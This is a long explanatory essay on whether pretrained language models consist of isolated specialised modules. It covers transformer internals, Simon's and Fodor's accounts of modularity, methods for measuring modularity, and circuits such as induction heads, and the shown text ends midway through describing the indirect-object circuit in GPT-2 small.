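# Is a Pretrained Language Model a Collection of Isolated Specialised Modules?

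## What would make a pretrained language model a collection of isolated modules?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Present-day language models are neural networks, which compute these probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training sets the coefficients in this chain, which are called parameters. In pretraining, a computer works through a very large body of text, compares the network's prediction at each point with the token that actually follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. This procedure reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The average would be 0 if the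 network always gave the right token a probability of 1.

Nothing in the training objective requires the network to separate grammar from geography, or French from arithmetic, or to combine them. Whether training produces distinct modules, and whether those modules exchange information, is therefore an empirical question.

The chatbots that most people have used are not pretrained models in this sense. *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* illustrates the difference with a model trained only to predict the next token. When prompted about capital cities, it produced more questions about capital cities, as if continuing a quiz sheet, instead of giving a useful answer. *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, a researcher's short overview of the field, describes post-training as turning a raw "base" model into one that can respond to queries and use tools. This usually involves further training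 on demonstrations, learning from people's preferences or other feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks that supply a reward. The model also learns the format of a conversation, in which user and assistant messages alternate and it writes the assistant's. "Pretrained model" and "base model" both mean the network before post-training. Much of the best evidence about the insides of language models comes from finished assistants, and findings about an assistant may not hold for the base model it started as.

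### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Suppose such a model has to predict the next token after "The dogs near the gate". Grammatically, the next word can be "are" but not "is", so the prediction has to depend on "dogs", even though the singular noun "gate" is closer.

The model first splits the text into tokens, five if each word here is a single token. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model) for each token in a table called the token embeddings. From then on it keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, at each of the five positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the internal activity of Claude models, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the bottom of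 the network, the vector at "gate" encodes little more than which token is there.

Each layer then adds to the stream in two ways, starting with its attention heads. A head computes a query vector q from the stream at "gate", and a key vector k from the stream at each position up to and including "gate". The weight it puts on a position is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of components in each of these vectors, and the weights add up to 1. The head also computes a value vector at each of these positions, takes the weighted average of the values, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at "gate". Information moves from one position to another only through attention. So if a model gets this verb right because the subject is plural, some head (or a relay of several) has carried something like "plural subject" from "dogs" to "gate".

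The feed-forward neurons, usually called MLP neurons after "multilayer perceptron", come second. They work at each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum w·x of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a function f that stays near zero unless the sum is large enough, and adds f(w·x) times its own fixed output vector to the stream. A neuron that becomes active after a plural subject, before its verb has appeared, could add a vector that makes plural verbs more likely.

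After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at "gate" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. Leaving aside some rescaling, that final vector is a plain sum:

final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention layers + outputs of all MLP layers

Every part of the model adds its output to the same stream, and every later part takes its input from that stream, so the architecture does not isolate any part from later ones. If one part is isolated from another, the isolation must come from the learned weights. For instance, the directions in which one part writes may have almost no overlap with the directions the other part reads.

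Engineers use the word "module" for the components of a model's architecture. *Facts in Stats* (2025) treats the token embeddings, the attention, the MLP and the unembedding as four modules. The experimenters trained models on data of low diversity while borrowing one or more of these components from a better-trained model. Borrowed attention patterns, which in effect set where in the text the model looked, brought accuracy on the positional part of the task close to perfect. Factual recall did not recover under any combination that left out the unembedding. The components evidently contribute different things, but every sentence on every topic passes through all four, and a transformer has them before training. Their existence therefore doesn't show whether training has produced specialists.

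A feature is a property of the text, such as "plural subject", that the network represents in its activity, usually as a direction in the residual stream or in the neurons' activations. A circuit is a set of connected components that together account for the model's behaviour on some task, such as the heads and neurons that make the model predict "are" in the example above. Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's activity to see which behaviour suffers.

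In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored along these directions interfere slightly, which a network can tolerate if they seldom occur together. As a result, each neuron takes part in several features. A specialised part of a language model may therefore be a subspace, a set of directions in the model's activity, that does not correspond to any distinct group of neurons.

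### Four claims in one

The idea that a pretrained model is a collection of isolated specialised modules, and that it lacks a global perspective for that reason, is a compound. Its components can be true or false separately:

1. The model has specialised parts, which contribute to one kind of task much more than to others.
2. The parts are separable: altering or removing one has little effect on the other jobs.
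3. The parts are isolated: each works without drawing on, or affecting, what the others compute.
4. The model therefore has no global perspective.

Hospital departments can be specialised and separable without being isolated. The radiology department is specialised because it only reads scans. If it shuts for a day, the pharmacy can still dispense, so the two are separable, within limits. But they are hardly isolated, because the radiologist's report goes into the patient's chart, which the pharmacist consults before filling a prescription.

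Specialisation can also occur without separability, and in a neural network this can easily happen through superposition. A neuron may matter far more for French than for anything else but still help slightly to represent ten other features, so removing it damages those features too.

Evidence that a model has specialised parts is often read as evidence that those parts are isolated. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) divided modularity into the functional specialisation of neurons and the grouping of neurons by function. They reported both in pretrained transformers, and found that perturbing the activity of a functional group significantly affected the corresponding function. These results support specialisation and, in part, separability. They don't show whether the groups exchange information while the model runs, because a group can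 be the main contributor to its function and still depend on many others for its input.

Experiments on heads or neurons could not by themselves show that a model lacks a global perspective. That conclusion also requires the premise that a system of isolated parts cannot have a global perspective, and how plausible that premise is depends on what a global perspective is.

Some writers make looser versions of the compound claim. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* contrasts evolved human intelligence with "the apparently fragmented bags of heuristics learned by neural networks". It suggests that the training procedure causes this fragmentation by always making the change that is locally best for the examples at hand, which favours local structure over a very general method that would only help across many situations. The writer admits that the theory is unpolished and that what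 humans learn within a lifetime also looks rather fragmented. "Fragmented" could mean specialised here, or isolated, or both. On some versions of the view, the heuristics in one layer use the outputs of heuristics in the layers below, so there are many connections between them.

### What counts as a module

Two older definitions, one from complex systems research and one from philosophy of mind, make the claims about separability and isolation more precise.

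In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon described what he called nearly decomposable systems. His example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between its rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and each room is divided into cubicles by thin partitions that insulate poorly. At the start every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later the temperatures within each room are nearly equal, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost one temperature.

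Heat flow in the building can be described by a table of coefficients r(i,j), each giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The coefficient is zero if the two cubicles share no wall, large if they share a partition within a room, and small but above zero if a wall between rooms divides them. If we list the cubicles room by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the table, and everything outside the blocks stays below some small number ε. In the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is then enough to describe the building.

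Near-decomposability is a matter of degree because it depends on how small ε has to be. Simon held that such systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems but are common in nature. For a language model, r(i,j) would be the effect of one part's output on another part's activity, and claiming that the model consists of separable modules would mean claiming that the large effects fall inside blocks.

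Every part of the model connects to the residual stream, so counting the stream as a part would rule out near-decomposability. Simon met a similar difficulty in economics, where one subsystem, consumption, has strong links to most of the others, and he adjusted his notion of near-decomposability slightly to allow for it. It seems fairer to treat the stream like the walls and air of the building, as the medium through which parts affect one another, and to ask how much gets through from each part to each other part.

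In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) wrote about human minds and what a mental system can take into account. He described a typical module as domain specific (it deals with one subject matter), innate rather than learned, unassembled (not put together from simpler processes), hardwired (it has its own dedicated neural machinery) and autonomous (it runs on its own resources instead of sharing memory and attention with other systems). He declined to give a strict definition, and by "modular" he meant modular "to some interesting extent".

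Not all of this carries over to a language model. Pretraining starts from random numbers, so no specialist in the finished network is innate, but that would be too easy a reason to reject modules in language models. Autonomy is also doubtful for parts that all use one residual stream. Informational encapsulation, which Fodor thought was perhaps the most important feature, does carry over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), since revised, explains that a system is encapsulated to the extent that, while processing its inputs, it cannot access information beyond those inputs and its own store.

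The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A viewer who measures the lines learns that they are equal, but they still look unequal. Fodor describes the data available to perception as "considerably less than the organism may know".

Encapsulation limits the information that flows into a system, and what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls inaccessibility limits what flows out. A listener, for example, grasps the meaning of a sentence but has no access to the intermediate analysis of its sounds and grammar. Even the most modular system Fodor had in mind passes on its final output, and a part that affected nothing would have no function. The interesting form of isolation is therefore one in which a part takes in little beyond its proper input and passes on only its final output. Keeping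 intermediate results inaccessible is hard in a transformer, because any specialised part that spans more than one layer has to write them to the residual stream, where every later part could in principle read them.

Simon's test and Fodor's can disagree about the same system, because parts that interact only weakly may still not be encapsulated. In the sentence about the dogs, the only information that has to travel from "dogs" to "gate" is whether the subject is singular or plural. Simon's definition allows a link that carries so little information. But the link determines which verb the model produces, and a grammar specialist that could not receive it would get the sentence wrong.

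It is harder to decide where a module's boundary lies. In the McGurk effect, a person who watches a mouth say "ga" while hearing "ba" reports hearing "da". Vision seems to influence hearing here, which would count against encapsulation. A defender can plausibly reply that speech perception is one module that takes in both sight and sound and is encapsulated from everything else. This reply is much less plausible for the double-flash illusion, in which a single flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes, because there is no good candidate for a single specialised system that would cover it.

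The same move is possible with language models. Whenever two supposed modules turn out to share information, someone can declare them one module. This is easier with language models because nobody has an independent anatomy to check the boundaries against. If it is repeated enough, the only module left is the whole network, which is trivially isolated. A fair test therefore has to fix the boundaries before examining what information crosses them.

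Neuropsychologists look for separability in the effects of brain injuries. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after an injury but keep the rest of their vision, which suggests that face recognition depends on machinery that other abilities don't need. Neuropsychologists find this inference more convincing when other patients show the reverse pattern. The two patterns together are called a double dissociation. Experimenters can deliberately cause comparable damage to a network by ablating parts of it.

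### Isolation by design

Some builders of language models isolate the parts on purpose, at least during training. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes FlexOlmo, a model for which different teams train specialised modules, called experts, in isolation and then merge them without pooling their data. A Danish project has built on the method so that institutions can contribute to a Danish-language model without sharing sensitive text. In an ordinary pretrained model, by contrast, one training signal, computed at the output, adjusts all the parts together.

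*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured the effect of splitting that single signal. The experimenters divided small transformers, of 125 million and 400 million parameters, into blocks of layers, gave each block its own training loss, and let no training signal pass between blocks. Prediction got worse, and more so with more blocks. For one design at the smaller size, the extra loss compared with ordinary training rose from 0.046 nats with two blocks to 0.132 with four (a nat is the unit of −log p when the logarithm is natural). In the most favourable case, two blocks at the larger size, the extra loss was 0.027 nats, or about 1.1 percent.

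When each block had to predict the next token directly, the lowest block reached almost the same loss as the whole stack, so the blocks above it improved the predictions very little. Each block acted like a complete predictor and did little to produce output that the next block could build on. The experimenters call this representation myopia.

These blocks were isolated only in training. Activity still passed upwards from block to block when the model ran, so the experiment does not test encapsulation. It does give a reason to expect interdependence in an ordinary pretrained model, where the loss at the top can shape the lowest layers to produce things that only later layers use. But the penalty for training the model's halves separately was just over one percent, so good next-token prediction by itself is weak evidence that a model's parts depend closely on each other.

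### Three senses of "global perspective"

The conclusion of the compound claim uses a phrase with at least three meanings, and isolation threatens them to different degrees.

One meaning is shared access, where information that one part computes is available to many others. For example, a calendar on a kitchen wall lets everyone in a household see that there is a dentist appointment on Tuesday. In neuroscience, global workspace theory uses this idea to explain conscious access. It holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors working largely in parallel and in isolation, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it reaches a shared workspace that many of them can read from. On this theory, one system can have both isolated specialists and global access, so finding the specialists doesn't show that global access is absent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a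 Global Workspace in Language Models* compares language models with the theory but doesn't claim that they have the full architecture, partly because a transformer has no obviously separable input processors.

Connected knowledge is more demanding because it requires facts and skills learned separately to combine into one consistent picture. Suppose someone has known for years that the number 12 bus crosses a bridge, and then reads that the bridge will close in May. If they also expect the bus to take another route in May, the two facts are connected. A person can know both facts without drawing that conclusion.

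*The base model lens* describes an apparent failure of this kind in a language model. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because he is her son, and the listener is supposed to overlook that the surgeon may be his mother. Assistants still answered "the boy's mother" when given an altered version to which that answer no longer applied. The paper proposes that pretraining contained many copies of the original riddle and few variants, so the model learned circuitry dedicated to the memorised answer. It infers this from the behaviour and does not measure the circuitry. The model would behave the same way if the memorised response shared information freely with the rest of the network but outweighed it.

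Finally, a point of view is a stable standpoint from which the model assesses situations and its own output. A restaurant critic has one if she applies the same standards at every restaurant and, on rereading her own draft, finds it unfair. Knowledge doesn't provide this, even when it is well connected, just as an encyclopedia with excellent cross-references doesn't assess its own entries.

The distinction between pretrained and post-trained models matters most here. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed that users of an assistant interact with something roughly like a character in a story that the model generates, and it leaves open whether there are sources of agency outside that character. *On the functional self of LLMs* asks how a pure predictor becomes something with a consistent identity, which presupposes that the predictor did not start with one. A base model can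 continue a bishop's sermon and then an atheist's pamphlet with equal fluency. That versatility may well be evidence against a stable point of view, but it does not require isolated modules. A network in which every part drew on every other could be just as versatile, because its training rewarded it for predicting both writers.

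## How is modularity measured in a trained network?

Researchers have four main ways to check whether a trained network has specialised, separable parts. They cluster its connections, learn masks over its weights, compare the components that matter for different tasks, or damage it on purpose. They developed most of these methods on image classifiers and small recurrent networks (which update one internal state step by step), so few of the numbers below come from language models. The methods can give different results for the same network, mainly because they define a part differently, as a group of neurons, a set of weights, or a direction in the network's activity.

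### Clustering the connections

Simon's near-decomposable systems have their large coefficients in blocks, and one can look for such blocks in a network's weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, did this by treating a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node. Two neurons in neighbouring layers share an edge, whose weight is the absolute value of the coefficient that connects them. For a division of the neurons into k groups, X₁ to Xₖ, the experimenters computed the normalised cut:

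n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the total edge weight attached to each neuron, summed over the group. A group with a volume of 10 and an outgoing edge weight of 2 contributes 0.2 to the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by k gives roughly the share of a group's edge weight that crosses its boundary. *GANC* (2011), a paper on clustering algorithms, explains that without the division by volume, a partition into many tiny groups would often get the lowest score.

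Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best partition of a large graph exactly, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. It starts from the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where A holds the edge weights and D has each neuron's total edge weight on its diagonal. The k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give every neuron k coordinates, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar ones. A standard algorithm then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. Any uneven set of weights will cluster to some degree, so the researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the procedure.

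In one experiment they trained feed-forward networks to recognise handwritten digits, using dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They then pruned away 90 percent of the weights and divided each network into ten groups. The average n-cut was 6.69, against 7.42 for the shuffled versions, so about 67 percent of a group's edge weight crossed its boundary, compared with 74 percent after shuffling. All ten networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffled versions, so the difference is statistically clear, but it is small. With so much weight crossing between groups, Simon would probably not have called these networks nearly decomposable.

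Large image classifiers were also reliably more clusterable than their shuffles, but mid-sized ones mostly were not unless the experimenters combined dropout with pruning. Some evidence suggests that the measure tracks function. Some networks had to add two different digits shown side by side, a task where processing each half of the input separately could help. These networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffles than networks that saw two digits of the same class, though they were not more clusterable in absolute terms.

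A cut based on weights alone ignores which connections matter on real inputs. It can also give an excellent, near-zero score to a trivial split. This happened with some of the networks Filan and colleagues trained, in which a few neurons had become practically disconnected from the rest, so they retrained those networks. In a language model, neurons in different layers affect each other only through the residual stream and attention, so it isn't obvious what the edges of the graph should be.

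Hod, Filan and colleagues (*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) tested whether such clusters have particular functions. They removed one cluster at a time from a layer and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random groups of the same size from the same layer. More clusters than chance would predict were unusually important, but in several networks the typical cluster mattered no more than a random group.

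The clusters were not specialised by class either. If a cluster had served mainly to recognise ships, removing it should have reduced accuracy on ships much more than on other images. In most networks, removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing a random group of neurons did. The neurons in a cluster tended to respond strongly to the same artificial image, so they probably share some visual feature. The method can flag a group as worth studying, but it doesn't identify the group's function or its relation to other groups.

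### Learning a mask for each task

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from the function and searched for the weights behind it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network on the full problem, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a target function, such as addition, and give every weight a trainable number l. The chance of keeping the weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), which starts at 0.9.
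3. Repeatedly sample which weights to keep, run the target task, and adjust the numbers l to improve performance. A penalty proportional to their sum pushes towards removing every weight that the task doesn't need.
4. Keep the weights whose probability ends above 0.5.

The mask either keeps each weight unchanged or removes it. If it could rescale weights freely, it could build a new function instead of exposing one the network already had.

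To test for specialisation, researchers trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. By this test, a feed-forward network was highly specialised. Using only the weights in the addition mask, it got 100 percent of additions and 0 percent of multiplications right. Using only the weights in the multiplication mask, it got 100 percent of multiplications and 1 percent of additions right.

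Removing a mask's weights and keeping the others is a more demanding test, and in it the separation between addition and multiplication mostly disappeared. Without the addition weights, accuracy fell to 13 percent on addition, but also to 69 percent on multiplication. Without the multiplication weights, of which there were 3.8 times as many, it fell to 17 percent on multiplication and 20 percent on addition. A recurrent network failed at both operations whichever set the experimenters removed.

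In their test for reuse, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A network could learn one adder and use it for both sums, but these networks learned two. When the experimenters removed the weights for the first sum from a recurrent network, its accuracy on that sum fell to 2 percent while its accuracy on the second stayed at 100 percent. Removing the weights for the second sum had the reverse effect. Two copies of the same function can therefore be as separable as any pair of modules, so separability alone doesn't show that parts specialise in different kinds of work.

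Csordás and colleagues also applied masks to small transformers. They trained a transformer from scratch on the full range of a set of artificial commands, such as "jump twice", then learned a mask on a subset that illustrated all the rules but left out certain combinations. The weights that the mask kept did much worse on the missing combinations. Those combinations evidently depended on weights of their own, although the same rules govern them. This is fairly direct support for fragmented heuristics, but a transformer trained on toy commands is very different from a pretrained language model.

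A mask can miss alternative paths through the network that produce the same answer. When the experimenters removed the hidden-layer weights for one sum but left the input and output layers complete, the networks still got around 90 percent of both sums right. Learning a mask may also create a function instead of finding one the network already had, because other researchers have obtained useful behaviour from random, untrained weights by masking alone. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking only half of the layers. Except in one very large network, accuracy mostly held up, which suggests that the masked layers were still computing what the unmasked layers had been trained to work with.

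### Counting shared components

A simpler comparison takes the set of components most important to task A and the set most important to task B, and counts the members they have in common. Csordás and colleagues used two versions of the count:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

IoMin = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Both measures are 0 if the two tasks' sets don't overlap and 1 if the sets are identical. IoMin is also 1 when the larger set contains the smaller one, which could happen when one skill builds on a simpler one.

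The number of important neurons that two abilities share, or don't share, means little without a comparison with chance. Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons, and an experimenter lists the 100 most important for French and the 100 most important for arithmetic. Two unrelated lists would share 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 neurons on average, give or take about 3. If the lists share 40, four times as many as expected by chance, that is good evidence that the two abilities use some of the same neurons. But someone who heard only that 60 of the 100 French neurons are missing from the arithmetic list might conclude that the abilities are mostly separate.

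The baseline should also respect the layers. If both lists come entirely from one half of the network, chance alone predicts 20 shared neurons.

Weight overlap between tasks is sometimes better compared with complete reuse than with chance. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained one network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how they scrambled the pixels. The network could have relearned only the first layer for each task and reused the later layers for all of them. But the tasks shared less than 20 percent of their weights as long as the network had free capacity. The amount of sharing also changed with the size of the network. For reasons like these, they avoided drawing conclusions from overlap alone where they could.

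### Damaging one function and sparing the other

Two functions can use all the same neurons and still be separable. For example, a layer with two neurons, h₁ and h₂, might carry a signal a, which function A needs, and a signal b, which function B needs. On one input, a = 6 and b = 2.

In the aligned version of the layer, h₁ = a and h₂ = b. Setting h₁ to zero destroys A and spares B, and setting h₂ to zero does the opposite, so this is a double dissociation. Now rotate the layer's activity by 45 degrees:

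h₁ = (a − b)/√2 ≈ 2.83

h₂ = (a + b)/√2 ≈ 5.66

The rotation loses no information, because later parts of the network can recover a as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b as (h₂ − h₁)/√2. But each neuron now carries a mixture of a and b, so removing either neuron corrupts both signals. To remove only a, an experimenter has to delete the activity along its direction, (0.71, 0.71), by subtracting 6 × (0.71, 0.71) from the layer's activity. This leaves about (−1.41, 1.41), from which B still recovers exactly 2.

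| Layer | What the experimenter removes | A receives (correct: 6) | B receives (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | neuron 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Aligned | neuron 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Rotated | neuron 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Rotated | neuron 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Rotated | direction of a | 0 | 2 |
| Rotated | direction of b | 6 | 0 |

An experimenter who only ablates neurons would conclude that the first layer is modular and the second, rotated layer is not, although both compute the same functions. Counting the neurons that the functions share would lead to the same mistake, because both neurons matter to both functions in the rotated layer. A language model is more likely to resemble the rotated layer because of superposition.

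### Looking for directions instead of neurons

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) turns this point into a test with three levels. A network has unit-level modularity if separate sets of neurons carry the two functions. It has orthogonal modularity if some rotation of its activity separates them, as in the example above. Linear modularity is looser still, because the two directions don't have to be at right angles. If a ran along (1, 0) and b along (0.71, 0.71), no rotation could separate them completely, but a map that also stretches the space could. The test limits how unevenly the map can stretch the space.

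To measure modularity in recurrent networks, researchers learned a map that puts the information for each of two tasks into its own subspace and everything else into a third. They set one task's subspace to zero at every time step, mapped the activity back, and measured accuracy on both tasks, then did the same for the other task's subspace. Each test gives one loss of accuracy on the task whose subspace was set to zero and one on the other task. The double dissociation index is the smaller of the two losses of the first kind minus the larger of the two losses of the second kind, or 0 if the difference is negative.

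One set of networks received noisy motion and noisy colour together and had to report one or the other, depending on a cue. The intact networks were right on about 87 percent of trials for each. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy by 0.364 on motion and 0.036 on colour. Removing the colour subspace lowered it by 0.314 on colour and 0.026 on motion. These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Although the scale runs to 1, a perfect separation would score about 0.37 here, because guessing is right half the time.

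In networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks at once, Saha and colleagues compared two tasks with little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They tried two versions of the function f that each neuron applies to its input. With softplus, which stays near zero for negative inputs, 74 percent of the neurons were specialised for one of the two tasks, and the index was 0.59 at the unit level, 0.73 at the orthogonal level and 0.70 at the linear level.

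With tanh, which maps every input into the range from −1 to 1, only 30 percent of the neurons were specialised. The index was 0.00 for units, 0.37 for the orthogonal level and 0.47 for the linear level. A search for the best assignment of whole neurons to tasks reached only 0.08. Earlier researchers had concluded from single neurons that such networks lack modular structure, but that conclusion was wrong at the level of subspaces. The separation is still only partial, because a random response would count as correct about a fifth of the time in these tasks, so a clean split should score somewhere near 0.75.

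The evidence on language models is different. Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that syntax and semantics dissociate "under subspace ablation", but their methods and results describe a retrieval test. They did not remove a subspace from a language model and measure which predictions got worse, and they list such behavioural tests as a next step.

For the retrieval test, they used three pretrained models, GPT-2 XL and two smaller Pythia models. They averaged each model's activity over the tokens of a sentence and learned a map from this average to a syntax subspace and a semantics subspace. The training examples were pairs of sentences with the same meaning in different words, or the same grammatical template with different content. On new sentences, they checked whether nearest neighbours shared a template in the syntax subspace and a meaning in the semantics subspace. Their selectivity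 score is 0 if both subspaces find the matches equally well, and 1 if only the intended one finds any.

When Saha and colleagues counted only the nearest neighbour in GPT-2 XL, dividing up whole neurons gave a selectivity of 0.00 for both syntax and semantics. A rotation raised this to 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for semantics, and a linear map raised it to 0.95 and 0.79. So information about grammar and meaning lies along largely different directions. They acknowledge that the semantics result may partly reflect vocabulary, since paraphrases often share words. Vocabulary is less likely to explain the syntax result, because sentences with the same template had few words in common.

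The language-model result is evidence that syntactic and semantic information are separable, but it does not show that the model uses them separately. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal well (R² = 0.77, where 1 is perfect) and another that did so for colour (0.76). Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks carried the information along these directions without depending on them. The same could be true of the syntax and semantics subspaces, which no one has yet ablated.

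### Can the search find modules that aren't there?

The search looks for directions that produce the desired split, and a large layer has so many possible directions that readers may reasonably suspect it would succeed on anything. Testing on fresh trials rules out simple memorisation, but several of Saha and colleagues' controls address this suspicion more directly.

In the motion and colour networks, replacing each learned map with random maps that stretched the space by exactly the same amounts reduced the average index from 0.261 to 0.0009. Shuffling the correct answers and learning the maps again gave an average of 0.010. For pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, such as the same comparison with and without a delay, the index never rose above about 0.05, even at the most favourable settings. Flexibility alone therefore doesn't produce a double dissociation in these networks.

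In an image model, shuffling the labels for content and artistic style reduced selectivity to roughly chance. The search also failed, as it should, to separate an image's content from its category, since the content of a picture of a seven determines that it is a seven. Saha and colleagues report no such controls for the language models. The test sentences for those models came from a different collection than the training pairs, which gives some reassurance, but a run with shuffled labels would be easy and worthwhile to add.

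The controls also don't remove a limit of the design, which is that the search only tries to separate two functions chosen by the experimenter. Success shows that those two functions are separable, not that the whole network divides into modules or that the two parts are isolated. In the motion and colour networks, removing the third subspace, which belonged to neither task, lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87 to about 72 percent. Both functions therefore depended on something outside their own subspaces, which is evidence against full isolation even in a network with a clear double dissociation.

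*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used a search that doesn't require knowing the functions in advance. It split the weights of a small pretrained language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into simple pieces that together approximate the original weights. The training procedure favoured decompositions in which the model needs only a few pieces on any given input. It also required the model to keep working when the other pieces are removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible, which is a much harder condition to meet than surviving one planned ablation.

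The pieces found in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. Ablating one head would remove only part of such a piece, just as ablating one neuron in the rotated layer removes part of both signals. The method assumes a kind of modularity, because it presupposes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. The evidence for modularity therefore has to come from how few pieces the model needs and how well it works without the others.

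## Which specialised circuits have been found in pretrained models?

Researchers usually find a circuit by choosing one narrow behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark, and tracing which attention heads or neurons produce it. The best-known examples date from 2021 and 2022 and come from small models without post-training. Since 2025, researchers have spent much of their effort looking for better units than heads and neurons, because a single head or neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations.

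### Induction heads

Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A good guess is that "sat" comes next, and making this guess requires no information about cats. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe two attention heads in different layers that produce it together:

1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each token to the one just before it. At "sat", it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "cat".
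2. An induction head, in the later layer, forms a query at the second "cat" that matches positions whose preceding token was "cat". It therefore puts most of its attention on "sat".
3. The induction head copies what it attends to, which makes "sat" more probable as the next token.

The same two heads would work on a repeated phone number or line of Latin. They specialise in an operation rather than a subject, so they lack the domain specificity of Fodor's typical module.

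Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which indicates how well it uses the earlier text. This advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same short window. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursley" when the name came up again, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

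Single-layer models cannot chain two heads. They developed no induction heads and gained little of the advantage. Changing the architecture so that a key could include the previous token gave them the advantage too. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the advantage.

Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their largest models. Induction heads and better use of context might both appear in those models simply because the model has started to combine its layers. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in somewhat larger models, apparently base versions from the Qwen2.5 family. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance when every induction head's output was set to zero. A 3-billion-parameter model became much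 worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so the damage was specific to induction heads, at least on sequences designed to need them.

In large models, researchers identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated random tokens. A head that passes can copy repeated tokens, but it may do other things on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues found that some of these heads also complete more abstract patterns, in which the earlier tokens are only similar to the current ones.

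### How activation patching finds a circuit

When a behaviour involves more than a couple of heads, researchers have to search for them. The standard tool is activation patching, which needs a pair of prompts with different right answers. Researchers run the model on both prompts and record the activity of every component. They then run it on the first prompt again, replacing one component's activity with its activity from the second. If the model becomes less likely to give the first prompt's right answer, that component was carrying information that differs between the two prompts.

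A component can affect the answer directly or through later components. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to distinguish these cases. It sends the replacement activity only along chosen routes, for example from one head straight to the output, and leaves the other routes unchanged. They worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that affected it directly, then the heads that affected those, and so on.

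Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a pretrained model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong answer is "John", the subject. They subtracted the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one, using the scores before they are converted to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over many such sentences, which makes the right name typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher score in 99.3 percent of the sentences.

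### From "John" to "Mary" in GPT-2 small

The circuit contains 26 attention heads of seven types. On the example sentence they work roughly as follows:

1. Previous-token heads add information about the first "John" to the stream at "went", the token after it.
2. Duplicate-token heads are active at the second "John" and attend to the first. They signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
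3. Induction heads are also active at the second "John". They attend to "went", because "John" came just before it, and contribute the same kind of signal.
4. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) are active at the final "to". They pick up the signal from the second "John" and write it into the queries of the next heads, which makes those heads attend less to "John".
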